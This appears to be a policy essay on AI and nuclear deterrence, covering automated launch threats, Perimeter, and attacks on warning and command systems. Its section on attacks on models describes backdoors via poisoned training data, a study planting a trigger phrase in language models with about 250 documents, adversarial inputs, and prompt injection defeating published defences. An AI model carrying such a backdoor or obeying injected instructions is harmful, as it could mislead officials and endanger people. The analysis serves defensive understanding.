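A state may want its rivals to believe that a machine is in charge. Thomas Schelling (1980) described the reasoning behind this as "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A threat to launch a nuclear attack on a state with a second-strike capability is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the state that made it, but a threat to do something that might lead to nuclear war is easier to believe. Schelling compared this to two mountain climbers tied together. Neither would jump to get his way, but one can move closer to the edge, where he might slip and take the other with him.

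A government that simply weighed costs against benefits would give in to such a threat if

p × L > V

where p is the extra chance of nuclear war if it resists, L is what it would lose in that war and V is the value of what it would have to give up. If the war would cost it 20 times as much as giving in, any risk above 5 per cent is enough. The state making the threat faces the risk of war too, so the winner is whichever side will tolerate more of it.

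With most nuclear threats, a person still has to decide to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that automation could make a threat more believable by leaving less of that decision to a person. They illustrate this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who lets a computer launch nuclear weapons when a rival crosses a certain line does something similar, because the computer will launch despite the risk of retaliation unless someone has programmed it not to.

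Automating nuclear launch makes a threat more credible only if the rival knows the state has done it and believes the decision can't be reversed. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that people would have to design and activate an automated launch system, and might be able to override it. A rival who suspects that an override exists must still guess what the leader will do. If both states irreversibly automate launch, neither can back down to avoid war.

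### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to retaliate after its leaders' deaths, and kept the system secret. Experts still disagree about whether a person had to approve the launch.

Schwartz and Horowitz describe a semi-automatic system that, once activated, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found such signs, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it passed launch authority to a more junior official in a protected bunker.

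*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, described a much more automatic one. In a crisis, the General Staff would send a coded message to activate a radio station near Moscow. If the station's equipment then detected nearby nuclear explosions and lost contact with the General Staff, it would put together a launch order, including the unlock codes, and transmit it to special communications rockets. These would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, sending orders that fired the missiles without any action by their crews. A small team at the station had only mechanical tasks. According to The Independent, other specialists at the time thought this unlikely but by no means impossible.

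The engineer Viktor Surikov gave a different account in a 1993 interview published in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. He said he and his subordinates had designed an automatic trigger that used seismic, light and radiation sensors, and that his institute's director and the Communist Party secretary for military industry had approved it. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, evidently while he was chief of the General Staff, rejected it on a trusted general's advice, and nobody built it. In the same series of interviews, Vitalii Kataev, a former party adviser on the defence industry, said the sensors would trigger a launch once leaders had unblocked the system, according to the summary in *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010). Some of those interviewed doubted that Perimeter was ever fully deployed, according to *The Dead Hand* (2009).

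During a Soviet test in November 1984, American intelligence tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart, which seemed unremarkable. Blair later learned that the first was a communications rocket that had transmitted the launch order to the second. The test showed that an order could reach a missile without passing through its crew, but not that sensors could trigger the order, because there had been no nuclear explosion for them to detect.

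Surikov's account deserves considerable weight because he had no obvious reason to claim that his own design had failed. But it survives only in the interviewer's notes, and Surikov may not have known about every later version. It seems more likely than not that a person remained in the chain, though it is unclear whether that person had any real opportunity to refuse. Specialists have been unable to settle the question even with help from the system's designers, so a government would have little hope of answering a similar one about a rival during a crisis.

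The secrecy is puzzling because a doomsday machine cannot deter anyone who has not heard of it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from this objection, which appears in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Even as a secret, though, Perimeter might have made a false alarm like Petrov's less dangerous, because leaders who were sure that their country would retaliate after their deaths had less need to launch on warning.

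Outsiders are also unsure about more ordinary kinds of Russian automation. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* explains that two command posts would probably have to confirm an attack warning from Russian satellites. But if the satellites reported enough signs of an attack, the warning might go to the top of the command system automatically.

### Testing automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Everyone read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. This first warning did not mention nuclear weapons.

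Participants then read that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO crossed this line. In the human-controlled version, he had given the order to the military in the usual way. In the automated version, AI would launch the weapon as soon as Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Members of the public read one version, and MPs read both in random order.

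Making the threat explicit affected the public more than it affected MPs. In the first survey, the share of the public who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. MPs' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose from 34.3 per cent after the vague warning to 38.5 per cent after the human-controlled threat and 39.1 per cent after the automated one.

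Automation itself had less consistent effects:

| Automated threat compared with human-controlled threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | 0.6 points higher (not significant) |
| Willingness to cross Russia's line | Lower; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | Slightly lower (not significant) | About 9 points lower |
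| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Significantly higher | 1.6 points higher (not significant) |

The wording explains some of the difference between the two public surveys. In 2023, respondents to the automated version read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the later surveys because a person might be able to override a real system.

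Oddly, MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they did not think it was more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters, but they did not test either explanation. The result is fragile because the difference of nine points corresponds to only about ten MPs. On the original seven-point scale, the difference was 0.18, with a p-value of about 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 per cent of the time. But the researchers appear to have counted only differences in the direction they expected. Counting both directions would raise the figure to about 8 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

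The public thought automation made an accident much more likely, but MPs did not. Schwartz and Horowitz think MPs may have more faith in the testing a government would do before using such a system. The change in wording cannot explain the gap, because the second public sample read the same text as the MPs. However, MPs answered questions about both versions and may have tried to keep their answers consistent.

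The greatest limitation is that participants were told what a government in a real crisis would struggle to find out. They read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) accept that a state might bluff about having such a system, but argue that even a modest chance that the claim was true might make a rival consider backing down. That may be so, but the effect would probably be smaller. If it shrank in proportion to belief, people who saw a one-in-four chance that the system was real would raise their estimate of the likelihood of nuclear use by about 3 points instead of 12.

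Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the vague warning, they made the public see Russia as more threatening, increased support for defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not add significantly to these effects. A leader who had already decided to make an explicit nuclear threat might therefore see little extra political drawback to automating it, at least in foreign public opinion.

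### Different ideas of deterrence

Even if a state knew exactly what a rival's software did, it could not predict the software's advice from that alone, because countries understand deterrence differently. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) makes this argument about Russia. The English word "deterrence" suggests a threat to respond to an attack, while the Russian word, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back" and includes acting early to stop an opponent from doing something. Russian strategic deterrence combines nuclear and conventional forces with diplomacy and information operations, in peacetime as well as in war. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also calls for keeping an opponent uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

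Suppose Russia moves missiles towards a border during a crisis to persuade NATO not to send reinforcements. Software designed around Western ideas might classify this as preparation for an attack and recommend sending the reinforcements sooner. Russian software might then classify their arrival as proof that the first move was too weak and recommend a stronger one, even though both systems were working as intended.

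Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials mainly gave it data that fitted their existing belief in American aggressiveness, so its assessments were biased. Those assessments contributed to the scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness in response to the NATO exercise Able Archer. The officials might well have reached the same conclusion without a computer, but the program could make their assumptions look like an independent finding.

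Zatsepina does not claim to know what AI Russia has put into its nuclear command. She quotes experts at a Russian defence ministry research centre who wrote in 2021 that AI should support decisions on using strategic nuclear forces, with officials making the final decision. This shows interest in such a system but does not show that a working one exists. Her argument also depends on how developers build the software. A system that compared several explanations of a Russian move could alert users to a misunderstanding they would otherwise have missed.

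### Does uncertainty make rivals more careful?

Uncertainty about a rival's AI could also make a government more cautious. If the government does not know what might trigger an automated response, it seems wise to avoid provoking one.

An experiment in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* only partly supports this idea. In early 2023, CSIS ran two wargames with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played a fictional nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a territorial dispute with another nuclear power. CSIS randomly divided them into groups that received the same information, except that only one group knew how much AI the rival used.

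The players who lacked this information made more effort to reach the rival through diplomacy, which fits the argument for caution. But in the first round they chose the mildest signal only 4 times, compared with 10 times in the other group. Medium-strength moves, which they used to test the rival's capabilities and resolve, made up 60 per cent of their choices, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. In the third round, after the rival had launched widespread conventional strikes, they responded significantly more forcefully, though still without nuclear weapons. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

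With so few players, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in perceived nuclear risk. Players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced many of the answers. No group faced a rival without AI, so the experiment tested the effect of not knowing about a rival's AI but not the effect of the AI itself.

Whether uncertainty encourages caution probably depends on what a government is uncertain about. A government that doubts a first strike would succeed has a reason not to launch one. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* presents Edward Geist's version of this argument, that AI may make military deception more effective. An attacker could then never be sure it had found all of a rival's nuclear forces, and deterrence would hold.

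Doubt about whether a rival is about to attack has the opposite effect, because waiting becomes more dangerous. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined how this doubt can turn a small initial danger into a much larger one. One side fears an attack, the other fears that this fear will lead the first side to strike, and so on. Secret use of AI could increase both kinds of doubt, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

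Even when uncertainty produces caution, it may not produce stability. Some MPs became less willing to defend Estonia when they read about an automated threat. Backing down would lower the immediate risk of nuclear war, but it would also reward the invasion and might encourage other states to make similar threats.

### What could states reveal?

Schwartz and Horowitz think compliance with a treaty banning automated nuclear launch would be extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to verify. Governments are very unlikely to share their source code because a rival might find a weakness in it. Even if they did, inspectors could not be sure that the program they had seen was the one running in the command post, or that nobody would replace it the next day. A physical barrier, such as a switch that a person must turn, would be easier to inspect, but inspectors would still have to rule out a hidden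 connection that bypassed it. States also have reasons to hide automation that breaks an agreement, or to make a threat more frightening by claiming automation they don't have.

Schwartz and Horowitz still favour a binding treaty because a state would face worse consequences for breaking a formal public commitment than for breaking an informal one. They suggest that each member also write the ban into domestic law. Intercepted messages and human sources might sometimes expose a violation.

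States could disclose, without revealing code, which tasks they have given to AI, which actions always require an order from a person, and what any automatic precautions would look like from outside. They could announce exercises that involve automated systems in advance and agree on a way to tell a rival quickly that a movement was unintended. They would want to keep exact trigger points, sensor weaknesses and training data secret, since a rival who knew the trigger points could stay just below them. CSIS also recommends unofficial talks and joint crisis exercises, so that American and Chinese officials, for example, can discuss how automation affects escalation before a crisis over Taiwan. Zatsepina considers progress with Russia unlikely while its invasion of Ukraine continues. Russia's policy of keeping opponents uncertain is another obstacle.

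A disclosure is more believable if it is made before a crisis. During a crisis, a state preparing a surprise attack would also say "our software did that by mistake". An explanation given in peacetime is easier to check against later events. In Johnson's story, China could have told Washington years earlier that a collision at sea might start its military logistics automatically. If American satellites had then recorded this happening after several minor collisions, with no attack following, analysts would have had good reason to use the 17 per cent figure instead of the 51 per cent one.

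## How could AI-supported warning and command systems be attacked?

An attack on a warning or command system could cause a false alarm, hide a real attack or cut communication between leaders and their forces. Hays describes the "always/never rule" for American nuclear command, which requires that the president can always use nuclear weapons and that nobody can ever use them without the president's authorisation. Cutting communications would break the first half of the rule, but a false alarm that led to a launch would break neither half, because the system would be correctly carrying out a mistaken decision.

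Attackers can exploit ordinary weaknesses in any military computer, with or without AI. Machine learning gives them more options, because a model's behaviour depends on the data it learned from and the data it receives in use.

### Attacks on ordinary computing

| Route | What the attacker needs | Most likely effect | Would the victim notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | A software flaw or stolen password, and a connection to the target | Stolen information or, with deeper access, false or missing data on screens | Perhaps only after months |
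| Suppliers | Access to a company that makes parts or software | A hidden fault that could cause a false alarm, a missed attack or a loss of communication | Probably not before the fault takes effect |
| Maintenance | Access to updates, test equipment or the people who service a system | False data, or the loss of a sensor or display | Probably, if staff check every update |
| Communications | Equipment that can jam a signal, or control of a relay | Loss of communication | Almost at once, though the victim may blame a fault |

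In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, false data entered the warning system between the sensors and the screens. An intruder in the same equipment could have put similar false data on the screens deliberately, without the changing numbers that revealed the faulty chip in 1980.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers routinely found serious weaknesses in weapons under development. According to Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018), the testers took control of systems with fairly simple tools and went largely undetected, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. The officials running the programs believed their systems were secure. These findings are eight years old and concern weapons in general, but they are a reason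 not to rely on officials' confidence that a system is safe.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) checked whether the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which designs and maintains American warheads, followed six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for cyber risks and monitoring them continuously. NNSA had fully adopted four of the six for its traditional computer systems, which include those used to design weapons, but none for the industrial systems that run its factories and buildings. It had acted on most of the practices for computers in or in contact with weapons, but had no strategy for the threats specific to those computers. Three of its seven main contractors did not think their contracts made them responsible for overseeing their subcontractors' cybersecurity.

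NNSA has since acted on all nine of GAO's recommendations. Most of the evidence GAO cites for this is new strategies, directives and guidance. The agency had lacked these, but having them does not show whether they would stop an intruder.

NNSA does not run NC3, so these audits are only indirect evidence about NC3. The DoD Office of Inspector General began auditing the cybersecurity of high-risk NC3 systems in January 2026, according to its *Project Announcement* (2026), but does not appear to have published any findings.

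The Pentagon has cut posts at the office that oversees weapons testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 a month later, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. Posts in its cyber assessment program fell from 10 to 5, then rose to 9. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. If the Pentagon reports fewer weaknesses in the next few years, that may be because fewer people are looking for them.

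### Known intrusions

In July 2025 hackers broke into NNSA through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-management software. NNSA was one of hundreds of victims. An anonymous source quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) knew of no sensitive or classified information compromised in the attack. Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been exploiting the flaws since at least 7 July (Salem, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*, 2025).

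A foreign intruder used flaws in Microsoft SharePoint to enter NNSA's Kansas City campus, which makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear components of American nuclear weapons. The Energy Department said the breach had affected "a very small number of systems", according to ExecutiveBiz. According to Eberly's *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility*, the intruder reportedly reached only office systems, not the equipment that makes the components. Prompt patching could not have prevented the breach, because Microsoft released its patches on 19 July, a day after the confirmed exploitation.

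A more recent intrusion came closer to warning data. Reuters reported in November 2026 that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform. One of its many applications combines air-defence radar data from across North America, according to the Reuters story, carried by The Straits Times as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026). One anonymous source said the intruders had reached the control plane, which manages the rest of the platform. Reuters could not establish who they were or whether they had stolen anything.

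The next day, another anonymous source in AP's *New details on the hack of the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) called the breach a minor nuisance that had not affected any classified or mission-critical system. This source said the hackers had got in early in the year, and Reuters' sources said the Air Force had discovered the intrusion only within the past month or so. If both accounts are right, the hackers probably went unnoticed for at least six months.

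None of these reports suggests that an intruder reached NC3. But a government might well keep such an intrusion secret or not know about it.

### Attacks on models

Data poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns. For example, an attacker could add false examples to the recordings used to train missile-track software, with missiles that have one unusual feature labelled "clutter". The software would learn to dismiss those missiles but might sort all others correctly and pass its usual tests. Engineers call such a hidden rule a backdoor. The attacker would need access to the training data, perhaps through a supplier. The most likely result is a missed attack, and the victim would probably not notice the backdoor until radar detected a missile with that feature.

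A rival can also influence the training data without breaking into any computer system. Software that recognises Russian missiles has to learn largely from Russian test launches, and Russia decides what American satellites see in those tests. If Russian missiles behaved differently in a war, the software might misjudge them even though every recording was genuine.

Language models are easier to poison because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the internet, where anyone can publish. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. This held for all four model sizes they tested, although the largest was more than 20 times the size of the smallest and the larger models had learned from far more clean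 text. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

This result matters because many people had assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. But it does not show that so few documents could teach a model something subtler, such as playing down one country's military preparations. The largest commercial models are also much bigger than the ones in the experiment. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought the risk of poisoning was still high, because AI is not yet good at examining itself. A military chatbot built on a commercial model could inherit a backdoor planted in text from the internet, even if the military guards its own documents carefully.

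An attacker can also craft an input that the trained model will misclassify, without altering the training data. In an experiment published in 2018, researchers put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign in about 85 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car. The attacker needs control over what the sensor records, as well as a copy of the model, a similar model or many chances to test inputs. This would be difficult against classified missile-warning software. Software that searches satellite images for mobile launchers may be more vulnerable, because the country being watched controls how its launchers look from above.

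Attackers could craft inputs that make image-recognition software overlook real missile launchers or report ones that do not exist. Stickers on a stop sign have caused this kind of software to misread it, although a person could still recognise the sign. An analyst who checks the image may therefore catch a mistake about launchers, but has little chance of doing so when shown only the software's label.

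Spoofing means feeding a sensor or model false signals that it processes as real. Spoofing a sensor can also work against systems that use fixed-rule software. An attacker needs equipment that can produce a convincing signal in the right place at the right time, and could use it to cause a false alarm or to hide real missiles among false ones. The victim has a good chance of noticing if a second kind of sensor must confirm the detection, because a false radar echo, for example, gives off no heat for an infrared sensor to detect. Breaking into the software that combines the two sensors' data might be easier than deceiving both sensors.

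Deceiving a language model can take much less effort. The attacker may only have to put a document or image where the model will find it, such as on a news site. The material can be false, or it can include text that the model treats as an instruction from its user, which is known as prompt injection. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against attempts to make models break their safety rules. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Newer defences may be better, but a government should not rely on one that only its designers have tested.

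A false document is more likely to mislead leaders about what a rival is doing than to cause a false missile warning. In the Chinese ship incident, a chatbot apparently produced a false claim without an enemy's help. A claim planted by an enemy could spread in the same way, and it might be harder to catch because the enemy could also plant supporting documents for officials to find when they checked it.

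### How AI helps attackers and defenders

AI has become good at finding flaws in software. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects a wave of fixes and says organisations must prepare for it now. These fixes will address decades of "technical debt", the problems that build up when organisations keep putting off software improvements.

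Attackers and defenders can both use the discovery of a software flaw, so the outcome depends largely on who acts first. Publishing a fix also helps attackers work out what the flaw was. Suppose, with made-up figures, that attackers need 60 days to exploit a flaw after the fix comes out, and that a military needs 90 days to test the fix before installing it. The military's system is then exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days but testing still takes 90, the system is exposed for 85 days. Nuclear systems may be at a particular disadvantage because they need careful testing.

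But installing fixes too quickly can cause failures. The director of national intelligence linked a November 2026 outage of the National Security Agency's classified communications network to work on patching PHP, software that runs many websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*). AP reported that officials thought fixes for flaws found by AI had probably led to that month's nationwide grounding of flights. In both cases, the defenders may have caused the kind of disruption an attacker would want.

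AI can also help defenders prove mathematically that software lacks certain flaws. Language models can write such proofs, and a computer can check every step. Without AI, this work is very slow. Proving that one small operating-system kernel, seL4, was correct took about 20 person-years.

A proof covers only the property someone has specified. It might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such proofs could make the software around a warning model much harder to break into, but they could not show that the model recognises every missile, because nobody can precisely define what every missile looks like to a sensor. Defenders therefore have better prospects against ordinary intrusions than against poisoned data or crafted inputs.

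### The cryptographic findings of late 2026

Encryption keeps messages secret, and digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message or a software update. A rival that broke the encryption could read military messages, including old ones it had recorded. If it broke the signatures, it might be able to pass off its own software as a genuine update. Forging a launch order would be much harder, because crews also check the order against sealed codes.

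On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of new "post-quantum" standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. The attack itself would need a quantum computer, and Anthropic said it had no practical consequences for today's security systems. NIST (2026), the agency that sets American civilian cryptography standards, assessed the research and remained confident in the new standards. The NCSC also said the research did not threaten post-quantum cryptography and advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026).

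The other findings concern cryptography already in use. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some current systems, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published research. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

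The NSA told the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography and remove several cryptographic methods that the government does not approve. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), it did not say that anyone had broken or weakened those methods. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common kind of cryptography, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He may be right, but this is his inference. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government will not say which methods are affected and that the experts who could explain are staying quiet.

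American NC3 should not depend on the methods the NSA listed, because none of them is approved for national security systems. Its suppliers may be more exposed, since some of those methods are widely used to secure websites and sign software. Replacing them will take time. An executive order from June 2026 requires the most important systems to change how they exchange encryption keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish. NIST now wants organisations to move much faster.

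### Is NC3 too old and isolated to attack?

Much of NC3 is old and has little or no connection to public networks, which makes it hard to attack from outside. Equipment too old to run modern AI also has no model for an attacker to poison. NNSA officials told GAO that current nuclear weapons are so old that they generally contain little information technology at risk, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*. Some newer projects are isolated too. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* says the developers of the Long Range Standoff weapon, a new nuclear cruise missile, do classified work on computers with no connection to outside networks. The known intrusions at NNSA are consistent with this argument, since they apparently reached only office systems.

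Modernisation is reducing this protection. Hays warns that replacing analogue equipment with digital systems creates new weaknesses in networks and supply chains. Weapons entering the American stockpile after 2030 may contain more information technology than current ones. For its new missile-warning satellites in medium Earth orbit, the Space Force plans a "digital twin", a computer model that receives real-time data from the satellites. The twin should help engineers find faults, but it requires another data connection, and an intruder could learn a great deal from it about how the satellites work.

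Even isolated systems need parts, repairs and software updates, and the companies that supply them use ordinary networks. An attacker who cannot reach a command post might reach a subcontractor that makes a component for it. GAO's finding that some NNSA contractors did not feel responsible for checking their subcontractors was therefore serious, although NNSA has since made the requirement explicit.

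NC3 shares some equipment with conventional forces, which gives more people access to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. One intrusion is therefore unlikely to disable everything, but attackers have many targets. If, for illustration, each system had an independent 1 per cent chance of an intrusion in a given year, the chance of at least one intrusion would be about 92 per cent. Most such intrusions would probably do little harm, because other systems and people would still have to accept any false data.

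Isolating a network gives the least protection against false information that people bring in. A language model outside NC3 might read a planted document and repeat its false claim in an intelligence summary, which an officer then takes into a secure command post. Software on the isolated network would not treat the summary as an intrusion.

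## How could a cyber intrusion lead to nuclear escalation?

The main danger of an intrusion into a nuclear command network is its effect on the victim's decisions. Leaders may discover the intrusion, misjudge its purpose and act in haste, or they may miss it and take risks they would otherwise avoid. The intruder would probably be unable to launch anything, because crews also check orders against sealed codes.

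### Spying that looks like preparation for an attack

A hacker who wants to disable a complicated network usually has to spend months inside it first, learning how it works. A spy who only wants to read its contents does much the same work. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) reports some evidence that the hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 began by spying and only later turned to sabotage. Defenders who find an intruder often cannot tell whether the goal is spying or sabotage.

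Suppose American and Chinese military aircraft collide, and Beijing orders a search of its military networks. The search turns up American code in a network that carries nuclear orders. Washington could say it was only watching for signs of a Chinese launch, but it would say the same if it were about to disable the network. If Chinese leaders assume the code is there to disable the network, they may disperse their mobile missiles or attack first.

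Searching harder for intrusions can make the threat look worse. For example, if there are 20 dormant intrusions and defenders normally find one a month, searching five times as hard will turn up about five in a month. Leaders may conclude that the rival has stepped up its hacking, even though it has done nothing new.

Even proof that the intruder was only spying might not reassure the victim. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, notes that stolen data could include the locations of mobile missiles, which the rival could use to destroy them. Foreign code in a state's network also proves that at least one defence has failed, whereas a state seldom knows whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite. The intruder could also use the same access to install more destructive code.

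Acton adds that a government may suspect a cyberattack without finding an intruder, if it believes its rival is skilled enough to stay hidden. Operators who would otherwise be held responsible for a breakdown also have a reason to blame hackers. A faulty chip like the one that caused the American false alarms of 1980 might look like sabotage today.

AI is likely to make the discovery of intrusions more common, because it helps attackers find ways in and helps defenders find attackers. The state that discovers an intrusion must still interpret it, and in a crisis it may have only hours to do so. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) warns that attackers could either corrupt a military model or extract sensitive data from it. A rival with a copy of a missile-warning model could practise on it until it found inputs that the model misread, so a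 theft that looks like ordinary spying can be most of the preparation for an attack on the model.

A breach also leaves the victim unsure whether it can still trust the model. Engineers can check whether anyone has changed the model's weights by comparing them with a stored copy. But if the intruder planted a backdoor by corrupting the training data before the engineers made that copy, both versions will contain it and the comparison will show no difference. Retraining and retesting the model would probably take longer than the crisis. In the meantime, officers would have to choose between using a model they no longer trusted and doing without it.

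Buchanan and Cunningham describe four ways leaders might respond to an intrusion. Leaders might use force because the intrusion frightens them, or because they already had other reasons to fight. They might also dismiss the threat as bluster, or take it seriously and still hold back. After examining American and Chinese policy, Buchanan and Cunningham concluded that the risk of escalation could not be dismissed, though they admitted that their evidence could also support the opposite view. They found no sign that China had carefully assessed the danger.

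### Attacks on shared satellites and networks

Because of entanglement, a state trying only to win a conventional battle can damage its rival's nuclear warning system. The United States used its early-warning satellites solely to detect nuclear-armed missiles until the mid-1980s, according to a passage by Acton quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. The satellites now also support conventional missions, including missile defence.

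In a conventional war over Taiwan, these satellites could help American forces shoot down conventionally armed Chinese missiles. China might hack a ground station that processes the satellites' data so that more of its missiles get through. The hack would also weaken Washington's ability to detect nuclear launches, and Washington would have to consider that China may be preparing a nuclear attack. It might respond with a nuclear threat or a higher state of alert, either of which could convince Beijing that the United States was preparing to strike. Acton calls Washington's misreading of the hack "misinterpreted warning". This can happen even if the victim doesn't fear losing its whole arsenal. When he wrote, American policy explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems.

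The attacker may not know that it has reached a nuclear system. Planners can estimate how far a bomb's damage will extend, but malware can spread through connections they don't know about, and they can't test it on the real network without revealing it. Acton notes that every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. The networks that support these weapons are a likely link between nuclear and conventional forces.

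It is uncertain how vulnerable the warning systems are to cyberattack. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) listed anti-satellite and precision conventional weapons as threats to radars and satellites, but said only that cyber weapons were "perhaps" a threat too. If one satellite ground station were lost, the radars would still work, so Washington could still detect an attack, though later.

AI could make this kind of mistake more likely if militaries use the same model for missile defence and nuclear warning. A cyberattack meant to let a few conventional missiles through would then cast doubt on the nuclear warnings as well. That doubt could outlast the attack, because checking that the model still recognises every missile it did before would be much harder than checking that a ground station is receiving data again.

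### When leaders doubt that their orders will get through

A government that fears losing contact with its forces has several ways to make sure they can still fire, and most of them make an accident more likely. It can plan to launch before the network fails. It can remove the electronic locks from its warheads in case hackers jam them. It can also authorize officers in advance to launch if they lose contact with their leaders, which is known as predelegation.

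Predelegating launch authority makes a communications failure a possible cause of nuclear war. Acton cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former American war planner, who found during the Cold War that officers were inclined to treat a blackout as a sign of attack. The United States no longer delegates launch authority, and blackouts are now much less likely. But fear of hacking could still lead a state to delegate authority to officers who can give a launch order without electronic communications. This is especially dangerous because such officers tend to be junior and numerous. If each of 50 officers had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 5 per cent.

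A state can take these steps because it believes its network is vulnerable, even if that belief is wrong. Russian experts disagree about how vulnerable their own country is. Acton quotes three who thought Russia's strategic command systems were so isolated and protected that hackers could probably not reach them, and another who thought cyber weapons might paralyse the whole system.

Such a government could also let AI software launch the weapons. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, thinks this might appeal most to authoritarian leaders who doubt that their forces would survive a first strike. Predelegation would mean trusting many officers, any of whom might join a coup, while automation would keep control within a small group. Johnson's argument is about incentives, and he notes that China does not appear to have delegated launch authority. Automation would also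 be a questionable remedy for hacking, because an intruder could try to deceive the software instead of a person.

### An advantage that nobody can reveal

An undiscovered intrusion may be more dangerous than a discovered one. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that a state can show a rival how many missiles it has without making them much less destructive, which helps both sides agree on how bad a war would be. But if the state reveals how it has hacked the rival's command network, the rival can repair the network. The hacker therefore has to keep quiet, and the rival goes on making threats that it can no longer carry out.

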